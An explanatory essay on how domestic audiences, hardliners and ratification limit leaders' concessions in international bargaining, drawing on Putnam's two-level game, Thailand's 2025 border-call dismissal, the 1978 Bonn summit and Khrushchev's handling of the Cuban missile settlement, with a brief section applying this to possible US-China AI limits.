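# How domestic audiences and hardliners limit a leader's concessions to a foreign power, and what this means for AI limits

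## What does it mean that a leader is constrained at home?

When one government asks another to give up a weapons programme, a strip of territory or a tariff, the answer depends partly on what the leader thinks of the terms and partly on people at home who are not in the negotiations. A president or party chief may think a concession is worth making, because it averts a war or gets sanctions lifted, but still refuse because voters, generals or rivals at home would punish him for it. The political scientist Robert Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, described such a leader as playing at two tables at once, with foreign counterparts at one and party figures, legislators and interest groups at the other. A sensible move at one table can be ruinous at the other, and a leader who fails to satisfy the people at the domestic table "risks being evicted from his seat".

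In a recent case, Thailand's prime minister, Paetongtarn Shinawatra, spoke by phone on 15 June 2025 with Hun Sen, Cambodia's former leader and now president of its Senate, about border land that both countries claim. She meant the call to ease tensions, according to WGBH's *Thai court dismisses prime minister over compromising phone call with Cambodian leader* (2025), but it caused outrage in Thailand because she seemed too friendly. Hun Sen himself leaked the recording, the BBC reported in *Thai court removes PM over leaked phone call with Cambodian leader*. In it, she called him "uncle" and criticised the Thai army. On 29 August the Constitutional Court dismissed her by six votes to three. The majority found that in negotiating this way she had put Cambodia's interests ahead of Thailand's, according to Khaosod English's *Paetongtarn Removed from Office Over Leaked Hun Sen Call* (2025).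 Her dismissal gives any Thai prime minister reason to be wary of compromising on the border.

### The terms

A *demanding state* uses threats, rewards or both to seek something from another state or its leader, the *target*. At the London naval conference of 1930, the United States and Britain were demanding states that wanted Japan, the target, to accept limits on its fleet. A *concession* is anything the target gives up or agrees to that it would otherwise have refused, such as a ceiling on the number of Japanese cruisers. In most trade negotiations, each side is both a target and a demanding state.

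A *domestic audience* is anyone at home whose reaction could lose the leader office, votes or obedience. It can include groups other than the general public, such as the armed forces in Tokyo in 1930, which, Putnam notes, had a special role in approving the naval treaty under the constitution as it was then interpreted. A *hardliner* is a domestic actor who prefers no agreement to most agreements the other side would accept, such as an admiral who would rather have no naval treaty than any treaty Washington would sign. *Hawks* are politicians known for favouring force or pressure, such as a senator who built a career on demanding sanctions. *Doves* are known for favouring conciliation, such as a senator who kept asking for talks. A hawk need not be a hardliner, because he may have wanted the sanctions in order to get a deal and be glad to take it.

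*Audience cost* is the term people most often use too broadly. *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) defines it as the domestic penalty a leader would face for making foreign threats and then backing down. The same logic covers other public commitments, such as a vow never to give up a programme. Suppose a president would lose 8 points of approval by quietly accepting a demand, but 20 if he had first sworn on television never to accept it. The audience cost is the 12-point difference, which comes from breaking his word. He would lose the other 8 points for conceding even if he had made no vow.

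The idea comes from Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, who modelled a crisis as a contest in which each leader repeatedly chooses whether to attack, back down or escalate. In his model, backing down does a leader more harm the longer the public confrontation lasts, and the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to give way. Evidence from real crises is much thinner. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, examined crises since 1945 and found hardly any in which the public punished a leader for breaking a threat as such. Leaders mostly kept their threats vague, and publics cared more about whether the policy was any good. But they also found plenty of evidence that people at home care about national honour, whether or not their leader has made a threat. The finding therefore counts against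 one narrow mechanism, punishment for the broken threat itself, and a leader may still have good reason to fear the 8 points.

The last term is *justification*, the public account, or story, a leader gives of why a concession is right. When Britain retreated from Suez in 1956, Prime Minister Anthony Eden could say that he was deferring to President Eisenhower. Snyder and Borghard list other common justifications: the opponent gave something in return, the loss is minor, or the case is unique and sets no precedent. Ali Khamenei, then Iran's supreme leader, justified concessions as "heroic flexibility".

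### Who can do the punishing

A legislature with a formal veto can block a leader's agreement without removing him from office. In the US Senate, for example, a treaty needs two-thirds of the votes, so thirty-four of the hundred senators can stop one. Both the president and the foreign government he is negotiating with can count the likely votes before he signs.

When an elite can remove the leader, he risks his job as well as the deal. The elite may be a party presidium (the small committee at the top of a communist party), a military junta or a ruling family. Its members need to coordinate, because a plotter shares in the spoils if enough colleagues join him but goes to prison if he moves alone. The leader's safety therefore depends a good deal on whether he controls the secret police, who could warn him of a plot, and senior appointments, which let him choose officials who will owe him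 their careers. Kim Il Sung of North Korea, who once purged seventeen of the twenty-six members of his Politburo, had little to fear from the rest. In Argentina, by contrast, members of the junta ousted three of their own leaders between 1976 and 1983. The Soviet elite ousted Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, two years after he took his missiles out of Cuba.

A public can constrain a leader by voting, protesting or refusing to obey, and refusing to obey requires neither an election nor a free press. In Putnam's example, a government in debt agrees an austerity programme with the International Monetary Fund, but the agreement fails at home if the trade unions withhold their cooperation, whatever parliament thinks of it. Publicity alone can also stop a deal. The American and Iranian governments both seem to have favoured trading arms for hostages in the 1980s, but the negotiations collapsed as soon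 as they became public.

Most real cases mix these kinds of constraint. In Thailand the public was outraged, but removing the prime minister took a petition from 36 senators, recorded in the Public Relations Department's *Constitutional Court Dismisses Suspended PM Paetongtarn Shinawatra from Office for Ethics Violation* (2025), and then a ruling by the nine-judge Constitutional Court.

Hyde and Saunders (2020), in *Recapturing Regime Type in International Relations*, argue that a government's institutions set a default level of domestic constraint, generally higher in democracies, which leaders can then raise or lower. A prime minister might raise it by putting a deal to a parliamentary vote that the law does not require, or lower it by negotiating in secret so that nobody objects until the deal is done. Autocrats and democratic leaders can both do either, though not with equal ease or risk.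 So some leaders who say they are constrained at home created the constraint themselves.

### Fear, pride and reputation

Outsiders can't easily tell why a leader refuses a concession. The leader may fear punishment at home, but he may also find the concession humiliating or wrong, or worry that other governments will see it as weakness and demand more.

Woodrow Wilson's case shows how easily an observer can mistake a leader's own convictions for a legislature's veto. The Senate never approved the Treaty of Versailles, but according to Putnam, the best evidence suggests that perhaps 80 percent of the American public and of the Senate favoured ratification with certain reservations, and that Britain and France could have accepted them. Wilson told the French ambassador, "I shall consent to nothing," and refused to accept the reservations.

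In 1898, Britain and France confronted each other over Fashoda, a post on the upper Nile. News of the French advance infuriated the British public. In the account that Snyder and Borghard draw on, the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, was inclined to be more flexible, but hardliners in his cabinet, above all Joseph Chamberlain, pushed him to stand firm. He then published the diplomatic correspondence, which showed the French how little room he had. Salisbury's own view was softer than that of the public and the cabinet hardliners, and this is the gap to look for when someone says that home opinion is holding a leader back.

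Reputation abroad is harder to separate from constraints at home, because voters care about it too. In survey experiments, Tomz found preliminary evidence that citizens disapprove of backing down because they value the country's or the leader's reputation with other states. Concern about foreign opinion can then constrain a leader through his own public.

In principle, we could distinguish these motives by looking at which concessions a leader would make in secret. A leader who fears only his domestic audience should be willing to make a concession that foreign governments know about but his own people do not. One who worries about his standing with other states should want the concession hidden from them, and one who finds it shameful will refuse no matter how few people would know. But secrets leak, as Paetongtarn's did, and leaders know this, so even a secret offer carries some domestic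 risk.

### A strong claim and a weak one

The strong claim about domestic constraint is that home audiences are the *main* obstacle to concessions, so leaders would agree to most of what they now refuse if they faced no threat of punishment at home. The weak claim is that home audiences are *one* obstacle, alongside distrust of the other side's promises, the leader's own beliefs and the value of what he would give up. The weak claim is hard to deny after a case like Thailand's, but the strong claim needs more evidence.

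Comparing secure leaders with insecure ones would help most. If domestic audiences are the main reason leaders refuse to concede, a dictator whom nobody can remove should concede more readily than a nervous coalition prime minister facing the same demand on the same terms. If the two refuse about equally often, the main reason lies elsewhere. Minutes, diaries and cables also help, because they sometimes show that a leader told his advisers he wanted the deal, or that he never wanted it. Timing is a third kind of evidence. If an agreement that has been stuck for years goes through on unchanged terms just after an election or a purge, domestic opposition was probably blocking it. If it goes through because the other side finally accepted inspections, distrust is the better explanation for the delay.

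Whether leaders lose power after conceding is a weaker test of domestic constraint than it looks, because leaders who expect punishment tend not to concede. Those who do concede are disproportionately the ones who thought they could survive it. The political scientist Kenneth Schultz made this point about threats. The more backing down would hurt a leader, the less often we will see it happen. Snyder and Borghard reply, fairly, that leaders do sometimes back down and that we can look at what happens to them. But a leader who concedes and then loses power may have lost it for other reasons. Paetongtarn's call may have been more the occasion for her dismissal than the cause. She belonged to a political dynasty with powerful enemies, and International IDEA's *Thailand* (2025) places her dismissal in a longer pattern in which conservative and military-aligned forces remove politicians connected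 to the Shinawatras.

The constraint may also be partly a bargaining claim. A leader can gain from saying "I would sign, but my people would never accept it" whether or not it is true. Putnam explains why with his notion of the win-set, meaning all the deals that people at home would approve, and quotes a British diplomat who called this "the natural thing to say" when a tough negotiation opens. In the 1954 talks over Trieste, a port that Italy and Yugoslavia both claimed, the weak Italian government warned that without some gain there it could lose the election. The British negotiator recalled that this card "almost always took a trick". What a leader tells the demanding state about his troubles at home is therefore poor evidence of how bad they are, and what he tells his own advisers is better evidence.

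### Why AI limits raise the question

An agreement to restrict the development or use of advanced AI would expose the leaders of both China and the United States to attack at home, since each country would have to hold back something that many of its people regard as the basis of future power. President Trump has repeatedly said that the nation that leads on AI "wins" and has argued that regulation could let China pull ahead, while Beijing accuses Washington of suppressing Chinese companies to build a monopoly, as ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reported shortly before a planned summit between the two presidents. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, reports that a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's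 rise. Either leader, if he signed, would have to answer people who had taken such language seriously. An editorial in the state-run Global Times, *China-US collaboration in AI not an option but an imperative* (2026), already offers one justification, arguing that all humanity shares the risks and that no country can deal with them alone. But even if nobody at home objected, another obstacle would remain. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational for either government only if it has enough confidence that the other is restrained too.

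## How does a two-level game limit what a leader can concede?

In 1978 the leaders of the big Western economies met in Bonn to agree on how to revive growth after the first oil shock. The American government wanted West Germany and Japan to stimulate their economies. The Germans and Japanese protested that prudent managers should not have to bail out spendthrifts, and Chancellor Helmut Schmidt complained about how much oil the Americans imported. Schmidt eventually agreed to extra stimulus worth 1 percent of national output, Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda promised new efforts to reach 7 percent growth, and President Jimmy Carter agreed to lift price controls on American oil by the end of 1980. Their governments then carried out almost everything they had promised.

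Putnam built his model to explain how this was politically possible. On his account, each leader had people at home who already wanted what the foreigners were demanding but were too few to win alone. In Germany, officials in Schmidt's office, his party and the unions favoured stimulus, while the finance ministry, the junior coalition party and the central bank opposed it. Schmidt privately favoured it too, but acted reluctant in public and "let himself be pushed". In Japan, the trade ministry and its allies used American pressure as an argument against the finance ministry. One finance ministry insider grumbled that the result was "seventy percent foreign pressure, 30 percent internal politics". American officials who wanted a tougher energy policy occasionally invited foreign negotiators to press Washington harder.

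Putnam concludes that neither the foreign pressure nor the domestic support would have been enough alone. He admits that it is hard to know what would have happened without the Bonn summit. Because he drew the model from this case, the case can illustrate it but can't test it.

### The win-set

The model divides a negotiation into two stages. At Level I the negotiators bargain with each other and reach a tentative agreement. At Level II each negotiator's constituents decide whether to accept it. Putnam calls this decision ratification, even when it is informal. In practice the stages overlap. Leaders sound people out before the talks begin, and they may drop a deal before a vote if they expect it to be rejected.

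Both sides have to ratify the same text, so constituents can only approve or reject it. If they amend it, the negotiators have to reopen the talks. Constituents therefore compare the deal with no deal, rather than with the agreement they would have preferred.

A deal must fall inside both sides' win-sets, the ranges of agreements that people at home would approve. If the win-sets do not overlap, no agreement is possible, however skilful the diplomats. Before the Falklands war of 1982, British and Argentine negotiators reached several tentative agreements, but London or Buenos Aires rejected each one for domestic reasons. Putnam writes that war became virtually inevitable once it was clear that the win-sets did not overlap.

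Suppose one state is negotiating for limits on another's weapons programme, on a scale from 0 (no limits) to 100 (everything it has asked for). The demanding state will accept 40 or more. The other state's leader would go as high as 70, so if the leader needed no one else's consent, the two governments could settle anywhere from 40 to 70. But the leader needs the consent of hardliners at home, and they will accept nothing above 30.

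| What changes | Hardliners' limit | Possible deals |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | None |
| A side payment or justification worth 15 points to the hardliners | 45 | 40 to 45 |
| A threat that makes refusal costlier | 50 | 40 to 50 |
| A threat that provokes the hardliners | 20 | None, and the gap doubles to 20 points |

The 15 points have to go to the hardliners. If the demanding state offers something that pleases only the leader, so that he would go to 85 instead of 70, there is still no deal. Putnam makes the same point about real side payments, whose value depends on how much they improve the odds of ratification and very little on what they are worth to the country as a whole. A small trade concession that wins over a wavering legislator improves those odds more than a large one for an industry whose representatives already support the deal.

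The demanding state could also close the gap by settling for 30, but it has its own Level II, and its minimum of 40 may be the least its legislature would approve.

### What makes a win-set large or small

The first of Putnam's three sets of causes is the preferences of people at home and the coalitions they can form. People who would lose little if the talks failed can be choosy about the terms. He compares them to workers in two-income families, who should be readier to strike than sole breadwinners. For the same reason, he expects large, self-sufficient countries such as the United States to sign fewer agreements than small trading nations and to bargain harder over those they sign.

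The effect of domestic division depends on what people disagree about. In the invented example, everyone in the target country wants fewer limits, and they differ only in how far they would go to get a deal. Putnam puts the Panama Canal negotiations and the nuclear arms talks of the 1970s in this class. On these issues, hawks at home make agreement harder. On other issues, people want different things from the agreement, and a divided country can then be easier to deal with than a united one. Suppose 45 percent of constituents would accept only deal A, 45 percent would accept only deal B, and 10 percent would accept either. Each deal beats no deal by 55 to 45, so the negotiator can sign whichever one the other side prefers. If 90 percent would accept only A, he can't sign B.

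When a negotiation covers several issues, a leader can sometimes build a majority that did not exist before. Most legislators might oppose higher oil prices, but some would change their votes in return for more export jobs. If those jobs depend on faster growth abroad, only an international bargain can supply them. This kind of trade was crucial at Bonn.

Political institutions are the second influence on the size of the win-set. Requiring a two-thirds vote almost always leaves a smaller win-set than requiring a simple majority. Strong party discipline makes the win-set larger because the leader can count on their own party to support a wider range of terms. Governments sometimes change these rules to reassure foreign governments. After Congress refused to abolish a customs practice that American negotiators had agreed to give up, a 1974 trade law guaranteed future agreements a straight yes-or-no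 vote.

Finally, negotiators can try to change the win-set themselves. They can trade favors for votes, as the Carter White House did when it offered public works projects to senators wavering over the Panama treaty, or they can draw on their own popularity. Some American car workers did not understand the profit-sharing plan their union leader, Walter Reuther, had proposed, but one reasoned that "if the Red Head wants it, I will go along". Negotiators can also try to change who takes part. Publicity tends to bring in people who care less about the talks failing, which is one reason diplomats like secrecy.

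### When ratification fails

So far the negotiators have known the hardliners' limit. Suppose instead that nobody knows it, only that it is equally likely to be anywhere from 30 to 50. A deal at 40 passes if the limit is 40 or higher, which has a probability of (50 − 40) / 20, or 0.5. A deal at 45 passes with probability (50 − 45) / 20, or 0.25.

The demanding state might still insist on 45. If it counts every point above 40 as a gain and regards a failed vote as no worse than failed talks, asking for 45 gives it a 25 percent chance of gaining 5 points, or 1.25 points on average. Asking for 42 gives it a 40 percent chance of gaining 2 points, or only 0.8 on average. Its best single offer is therefore 45, even though the hardliners will reject it three times out of four. The target's leader, who has to live with the defeat at home, would much rather sign at 40.

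Putnam calls it *involuntary defection* when a leader signs an agreement in good faith and then loses the vote to ratify it. This differs from ordinary cheating, in which a government could keep its word but gains more by breaking it. On 1 March 2003, for example, the Turkish parliament rejected an agreement that would have let 62,000 American troops deploy through south-eastern Turkey and open a northern front against Saddam Hussein. *Uncertainty and Ratification Failure* (Kibris, 2010) describes how little either government expected this. Parliament had passed a preliminary resolution in February, which misled both sides. Workers had already prepared Turkish ports for the troops, and ships carrying 35,000 American soldiers were waiting off the coast. The Bush administration had to change its war plans at the last minute.

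A leader can ask legislators what they would accept, but Kibris explains why their answers may not help. What legislators tell their leader in public also reaches the foreign negotiator, so legislators who want better terms have reason to sound harder to please than they are. The leader knows this and discounts what they say. Under certain assumptions, the leader learns nothing useful from them before the talks. Some evidence suggests that leaders are often this poorly informed. The sociologist Peter Evans, whom Kibris quotes, reviewed a set of case studies and found no sign that leaders judged their own domestic politics much better than the other side's.

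Ratification seems to fail only when a leader is unsure what his own constituents will accept. Iida (1993), in *When and How Do Domestic Constraints Matter?*, modeled the two-level game mathematically and found that ratification is not a problem if the leader knows what they will accept, even when the two governments are uncertain about each other. If he doesn't know, success is no longer guaranteed.

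Fear of a failed vote can be enough to prevent a deal. From 1985 to 1987 the West German government doubted that the Reagan administration could get any promised cut in the budget deficit through American politics, however sincere the president was. Putnam considers this doubt a key obstacle to economic cooperation in those years. A leader who has changed his mind about a deal can also let the vote fail and blame his parliament.

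### Do tied hands get better terms?

A small win-set can help a leader as long as it is not too small. In the invented example, a leader who could act alone might have to concede as much as 70. If his hardliners will accept conceding no more than 45, the demanding state will still sign, because it wants at least 40. The economist Thomas Schelling described this advantage in 1960, in a passage that Putnam quotes: "The power of a negotiator often rests on a manifest inability to make concessions". Political scientists call this idea the Schelling conjecture. During the Panama Canal talks, the American secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that sixty-seven senators would have to accept the treaty, and Carter wrote to Panama's leader, Omar Torrijos, that further American concessions would seriously threaten the treaty's chances in the Senate.

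Leaders therefore have a reason to exaggerate the opposition they face. If the hardliners would accept 50, a leader who convinces the demanding state that they would accept no more than 42 can concede up to 8 points less. But he doesn't know the other side's minimum either, and if it is 45, his exaggeration prevents a deal that both countries would have ratified. Trying to make the claim convincing can also make it true, because a leader who rallies the public against foreign demands may be unable to calm people down when he wants to compromise.

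The demanding state knows about this incentive and discounts what it hears. It may insist that the leader secure some room for manoeuvre at home before talks begin, or pretend to doubt his ability to deliver so that he will offer more. The leader must persuade it that the deal on the table will pass but that anything slightly worse will not. Before Bonn, Carter sent Senator Robert Byrd to see the Germans, then discussed his political problems with Schmidt at length in private. He convinced Schmidt that freeing oil prices immediately was impossible but that doing so by 1981 was feasible. A diplomat for a secure dictatorship, by contrast, can't easily claim that domestic pressure rules out a bad deal, so Putnam infers that a government's strength at home can be a weakness in negotiations.

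Formal models support the Schelling conjecture only under certain conditions. Iida found that domestic constraints may or may not improve a leader's bargaining position. Milner and Rosendorff (1997), in *Democratic Politics and International Trade Negotiations*, found that a leader can use a hawkish legislature to get more out of a foreign government only if the legislature is not too hawkish. In the example, hardliners who stop at 45 improve the leader's terms, but those who stop at 30 leave him with nothing. When an upcoming election makes the leader unsure what the next legislature will want, deeper divisions between leader and legislature reduce his influence abroad and make a failed vote more likely.

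Those models mostly constrain only one side. Tarar (2001) constrained both in *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints*. A heavily constrained negotiator still does better than if neither side had constraints, as long as the other side's constraints are only low or medium. When information is incomplete, the result can be the opposite of what Schelling expected. In one outcome of the model, the two sides delay so long that both are worse off than if neither had constraints.

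Humphreys, in *Strategic Ratification*, finds more support for the conjecture. Most earlier models assume that the people at home get a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. If they prefer any likely deal to the status quo, they will approve whatever they are offered, so the need for their approval makes no difference. In practice, negotiators often return to the table after a rejection. Humphreys allowed for this and found that when the status quo is painful for everyone, the need for ratification almost always helps the negotiator, because his constituents can hold out for a better deal. The exceptions are when the negotiators are very impatient and the issue is hard to divide.

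Melnick and Smith (2022), in *International Negotiations in the Shadow of Elections*, point out that formal ratification is rare and that leaders worry more about the next election. In their model, a foreign power offers terms to a leader, who then faces a vote. A hawk prefers no deal to a harsh one, so after the election she can get a harsh deal softened by threatening to abandon it. A dove can't make that threat because he would rather keep even a harsh deal. If voters care about who will handle the next round better, the hawk gains from leaving a problem unsolved. She may reject a moderate deal that suits both countries, because voters would need her less once it was in force. In extreme cases, she signs worse terms than a dove would have accepted, so that voters keep her on to renegotiate them.

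All these results follow from assumptions and show what could happen. *Domestic and International Asymmetries in US-EU Trade Negotiations* (2000), a study of actual talks, supports Schelling by attributing the EU's frequent successes against the United States to the way its institutions constrain its negotiators. Schelling's broader idea, that governments deliberately tie their own hands to be believed, is more doubtful. In *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, Reiter (2025) traces the idea to the American search for credible threats of war in the 1950s and argues that states do not tie their hands when they commit themselves to fight. Threats of war differ from treaties, but Reiter's argument is a reason not to assume that leaders seek out constraints just because theory suggests they would gain from them.

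In the models, domestic limits on a leader's concessions help that leader most when both sides know those limits, but real governments often don't know them. Putnam reports that the negotiators at Bonn were usually wrong about one another's domestic politics, even though they were allies.

### Foreign pressure inside the target country

Putnam uses the word *reverberation* for foreign pressure that changes opinion at home and so changes the win-set. At Bonn it favoured agreement. Dieter Hiss, the German official who prepared the summit for Schmidt, later wrote that a summit changes national policy only by moving public opinion and political groups, and that this is often enough to turn a strong minority into a majority. One German who was slow to support the stimulus plan said he did so because even the cautious Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central bankers, supported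 it. Leaders also quote summit statements at home to change opinion, and one of Schmidt's aides privately described such an argument as "not intellectually valid, but politically useful".

The side making demands can also try to win over domestic opponents directly. In 1977 the International Monetary Fund's demands for austerity in Italy angered the unions and the left-wing parties. The Fund's negotiator met their leaders and reworked the proposal around long-term investment and recovery, but kept the short-term demands. The Communists supported the new version until a split in the party ended their support.

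Pressure can also backfire if it angers people more than it frightens them, as in the last line of the table. Suppose fear of sanctions makes the hardliners willing to concede 20 points more, but resentment at being threatened makes them willing to concede 30 points less. Their limit falls from 30 to 20, and the demanding state is worse off than if it had made no threat.

Putnam thinks backlash is probably the less common result, because governments will avoid public pressure when they can see that it does harm. That reasoning is weaker if governments misread each other's politics as badly as he says they do. He expects backlash to be more likely when people see the foreign government as an adversary, and persuasion to work best between countries with close relations. Many Americans and Chinese see each other's governments as adversaries, so pressure from either government over AI would be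 more likely to cause backlash and less likely to persuade.

### The leader's own veto

For simplicity, Putnam first treats the leader as an agent with no views of his own. He then drops this assumption because a leader can refuse a deal that his country would have ratified. If the hardliners in the example would go to 45 but the leader would stop at 35, the leader's limit prevents a deal, rather than the hardliners'.

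Putnam's main example is Woodrow Wilson's refusal to accept reservations to the Treaty of Versailles. Kibris treats the treaty as a case of involuntary defection, because Wilson believed the Senate was bound to approve it. Each description fits part of the story, since Wilson first misjudged the Senate and then refused to compromise with it.

A leader may also refuse a deal that would offend his own supporters. Every politician has spent years assembling a particular group of supporters, and he could lose them by making an agreement that would pass only with his opponents' votes. When West Germany and the United States were negotiating over the neutron bomb in 1978, a Christian Democratic government in Bonn might have been able to ask the Americans to deploy it, but this was nearly impossible for Schmidt's Social Democrats.

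Sometimes the public wants a deal more than the leader does. In early 1987, Europeans were more willing than their governments to accept Mikhail Gorbachev's proposal to remove two classes of nuclear missile from the continent. If refusing such a deal would threaten a leader's hold on office, and the other side knows it, domestic opinion pushes the leader towards concessions. Putnam thinks American discontent with the Vietnam War affected the terms reached in Paris this way.

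### Objections to the model

Putnam developed his ideas largely from economic bargaining among allies, who expected to deal with each other again and had little fear of being cheated. The Bonn agreement did not make one country's promises conditional on another's, and the Germans and Japanese had enacted their parts more than six months before Carter acted on oil prices. Rivals negotiating over weapons can't count on such goodwill, so a deal inside both win-sets may still fail because neither government believes the other will keep it.

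Putnam discusses security cases, including Panama and the Falklands. *Double-Edged Diplomacy*, which he later edited with Evans and Jacobson, collects eleven studies on subjects including nuclear disarmament and human rights. So the model is useful outside economics, as long as the analyst considers trust between the two sides separately.

A more serious objection is that "ratification" has no clear meaning in an autocracy. Putnam stretches the word to cover any decision at home that an agreement needs, and stipulates that we can convert different kinds of power into something like votes. We can count the votes for a treaty in the US Senate, but we usually can't do the equivalent for a party presidium or a supreme leader's circle. The explanation can then become circular, because we infer whether a deal was inside the win-set from whether the leader signed it. To avoid this, an analyst has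 to identify who could block a deal, and by what means, before knowing how the talks ended. Even then, an autocrat may be able to change his own win-set at will. The Yugoslav negotiator at the Trieste talks of 1954 later played down the difficulty of persuading Slovenes who still claimed the territory, since Tito's government could "always influence public opinion if it wants to".

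## Did backing down over Cuba bring down Khrushchev?

In 1962 Nikita Khrushchev headed both the Soviet party and the Soviet government, but a majority of the party Presidium could still overrule him. His Presidium colleagues forced him out of both posts in October 1964, almost two years after he withdrew his missiles from Cuba, and popular histories often link the two events. A BBC summary reprinted in Macau Daily Times' *This day in history* lists his "humiliating climb-down" among the causes, along with failed farm and industrial policies and quarrels with China. If the climb-down did lead to his removal, other leaders have good reason to refuse a demand backed by threats, even when they would rather accept it.

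### The settlement

On 22 October 1962 President John F. Kennedy announced that the United States had discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and he declared a naval blockade of the island. Six days later Khrushchev announced that he was withdrawing the missiles in return for an American pledge not to invade. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022) describes a secret part of the bargain. Hours before Khrushchev's decision, the president's brother Robert met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and agreed that the United States would remove its Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey, where they were within range of Soviet territory. The Americans insisted that nobody present this as a trade, and it stayed secret for almost three decades. Even the ten letters the two leaders exchanged do not mention the deal, according to Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2010).

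The men who later removed Khrushchev had approved the public half of this bargain. On 25 October, according to Presidium notes in the Wilson Center Digital Archive (1962), he proposed offering to dismantle the missiles, when the moment seemed right, if Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba. Another record in the archive shows that six colleagues, including Leonid Brezhnev, Mikhail Suslov and Alexei Kosygin, called this "a correct and reasonable tactic". Two days later Khrushchev himself dictated a letter that also demanded the removal of American weapons from Turkey, according to the archive's *Central Committee of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Presidium Protocol* (1962). Brezhnev, Suslov and Kosygin were present on 28 October when he told the Presidium that the Soviet side agreed to dismantle the missiles, according to the archive's protocol for that day.

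In Putnam's terms, the people whose consent Khrushchev needed had ratified the concession before it became public. But the notes are too terse to show whether anyone agreed only because Khrushchev wanted it.

### What he could say at home

On 30 October, Khrushchev tried out his justification on the Czechoslovak party leader, Antonín Novotný, at the Kremlin. "I am of the opinion that we won," he said, because the Americans had promised not to attack Cuba. He also thought it was good that the world now saw him as the man who had saved peace. But he misled even this ally, telling him that he had dropped his demand about the American missiles in Turkey and settled for the pledge on Cuba.

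Khrushchev gave his full public account to the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament, on 12 December, and Pravda printed it the next day. In *Доклад товарища Н. С. Хрущева* ("Report of Comrade N. S. Khrushchev"), Khrushchev (1962) maintained that he had sent the missiles only to defend Cuba. He described an invasion force of about 100,000 soldiers and 183 ships, and said that on the morning of 27 October he had received information that the attack would come within two or three days. He argued that once the Americans had publicly promised not to invade, the missiles had served their purpose and could be withdrawn.

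Khrushchev also argued that the Soviet Union had lost nothing. It could already strike the United States from its own territory, so it had no military need for a base on a small, distant island. Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, had been pleased about the withdrawal, but Khrushchev told him that the forty missiles now covered the Soviet Union's western borders, and reminded him that changing the order of the terms does not change the sum.

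Khrushchev openly admitted that he had made concessions. He said both sides had given way, and anyone who claimed the Americans had forced him to retreat would have to say he had forced them to retreat as well. He told the deputies a fable about two goats that meet on a narrow bridge over a chasm. Neither will let the other pass, so they butt heads until both fall in. He argued that "madmen" in Washington wanted a war, and that a Soviet leader who refused all compromise would only have helped them.

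Khrushchev's justification uses two of the arguments that Snyder and Borghard list, that the opponent gave something in return and that the loss is minor, and adds the claim that refusing would have led to catastrophe. It was weakest on what the Americans had given, because everything he listed was either a promise or the end of something they had started during the crisis, such as the blockade, the build-up of troops in Florida and the call-up of reservists. A sceptic could reply that he had shipped missiles across the Atlantic and taken them back in exchange for Kennedy's promise.

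Khrushchev could have answered that sceptic by pointing to the Jupiters, American nuclear missiles that had been near the Soviet border since before the crisis. Removing them was a concession of the same kind as his own. Yet when he described his message of 27 October to the Supreme Soviet, he mentioned only the terms on Cuba and left out its demand about Turkey. The secrecy probably hurt him less in the Presidium, where colleagues at least knew he had made the demand, than among the officers, regional party secretaries and foreign communists who had to judge from the public terms.

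Secrecy also made the retreat look worse abroad. About two weeks after the crisis, Pentagon analysts who did not know about the trade concluded that the threat of military action had made the Soviets withdraw. In his December speech, Khrushchev complained that Western politicians, including Adenauer and the British foreign secretary, were now praising "firmness". Their boasts contradicted the story he was telling at home, but he had agreed not to reveal the trade, which would have been his best reply.

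Revealing the trade for the Jupiter missiles in Turkey would have made the bargain look fairer to a Soviet general, but it would also have undermined Khrushchev's claim that he had acted only for Cuba's sake. In the spring of 1963, while Fidel Castro was visiting the Soviet Union, Khrushchev was reading a document aloud to him and accidentally included the passage about Turkey. Castro asked him to read it again. Castro recalled in 1992 that he took the passage as proof that the Soviets had used his country as an "exchange token", since removing missiles from Turkey had nothing to do with defending Cuba.

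### The attack from China

China's leaders were competing with Khrushchev for influence over the world's communist parties, and they immediately rejected his claim that withdrawing the missiles had saved peace. *Background Of Strife To Moscow Meeting*, a newspaper report from November 1962, quotes a *People's Daily* editorial that called the claim "pure nonsense". China later accused him of adventurism for putting the missiles in and of capitulationism for taking them out. The public quarrel lasted for the rest of his time in office. *The Great Debate* (Foreign Languages Press, 2022) collects the Chinese party's side of it, from an exchange of letters in February 1963 to his dismissal.

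Khrushchev could not easily answer both accusations together. He needed to say that the danger of war had been small to show that sending the missiles had not been reckless, but he needed to say that war had been very close to show that withdrawing them had not been surrender. He told the Supreme Soviet that war had been very close. The better he defended the retreat, the more he invited people to ask who had brought the world so near to disaster.

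Some outsiders immediately expected trouble for Khrushchev at home. Unnamed "qualified sources" in *Khrushchev's Control Could Be Slipping*, a press report of 31 October 1962, said that his control was under serious strain and that colleagues led by the defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, had favoured a harsher response to the blockade. The sources admitted that they saw no sign yet that he had lost any power.

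### October 1964

The Russian historian and journalist Leonid Mlechin reconstructs Khrushchev's removal in *Октябрьский (1964 г.) Пленум и судьба страны* (2014) ("The October 1964 plenum and the fate of the country"). He gives no references, so the private conversations he reports are hard to check, but he prints the resolution the plotters began with.

They met on 12 October, after months of secret talks, while Khrushchev was on holiday at Pitsunda on the Black Sea. Brezhnev chaired the meeting. Their resolution had three points and did not mention Cuba. It called for an urgent discussion, with Khrushchev present, of unspecified questions about the next Central Committee meeting and the five-year plan. It withdrew a memorandum on farming that he had sent to party organisations in July, and called its guidance confused. It also summoned the Central Committee's members to Moscow, since that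 larger body formally chose the party leader.

Someone then had to telephone Khrushchev, and nobody wanted to. Brezhnev finally made the call and told him that questions had come up about the farming memorandum. According to one of the men present, Brezhnev was pale and his voice shook. Khrushchev grumbled that they couldn't manage a day without him, but agreed to fly back.

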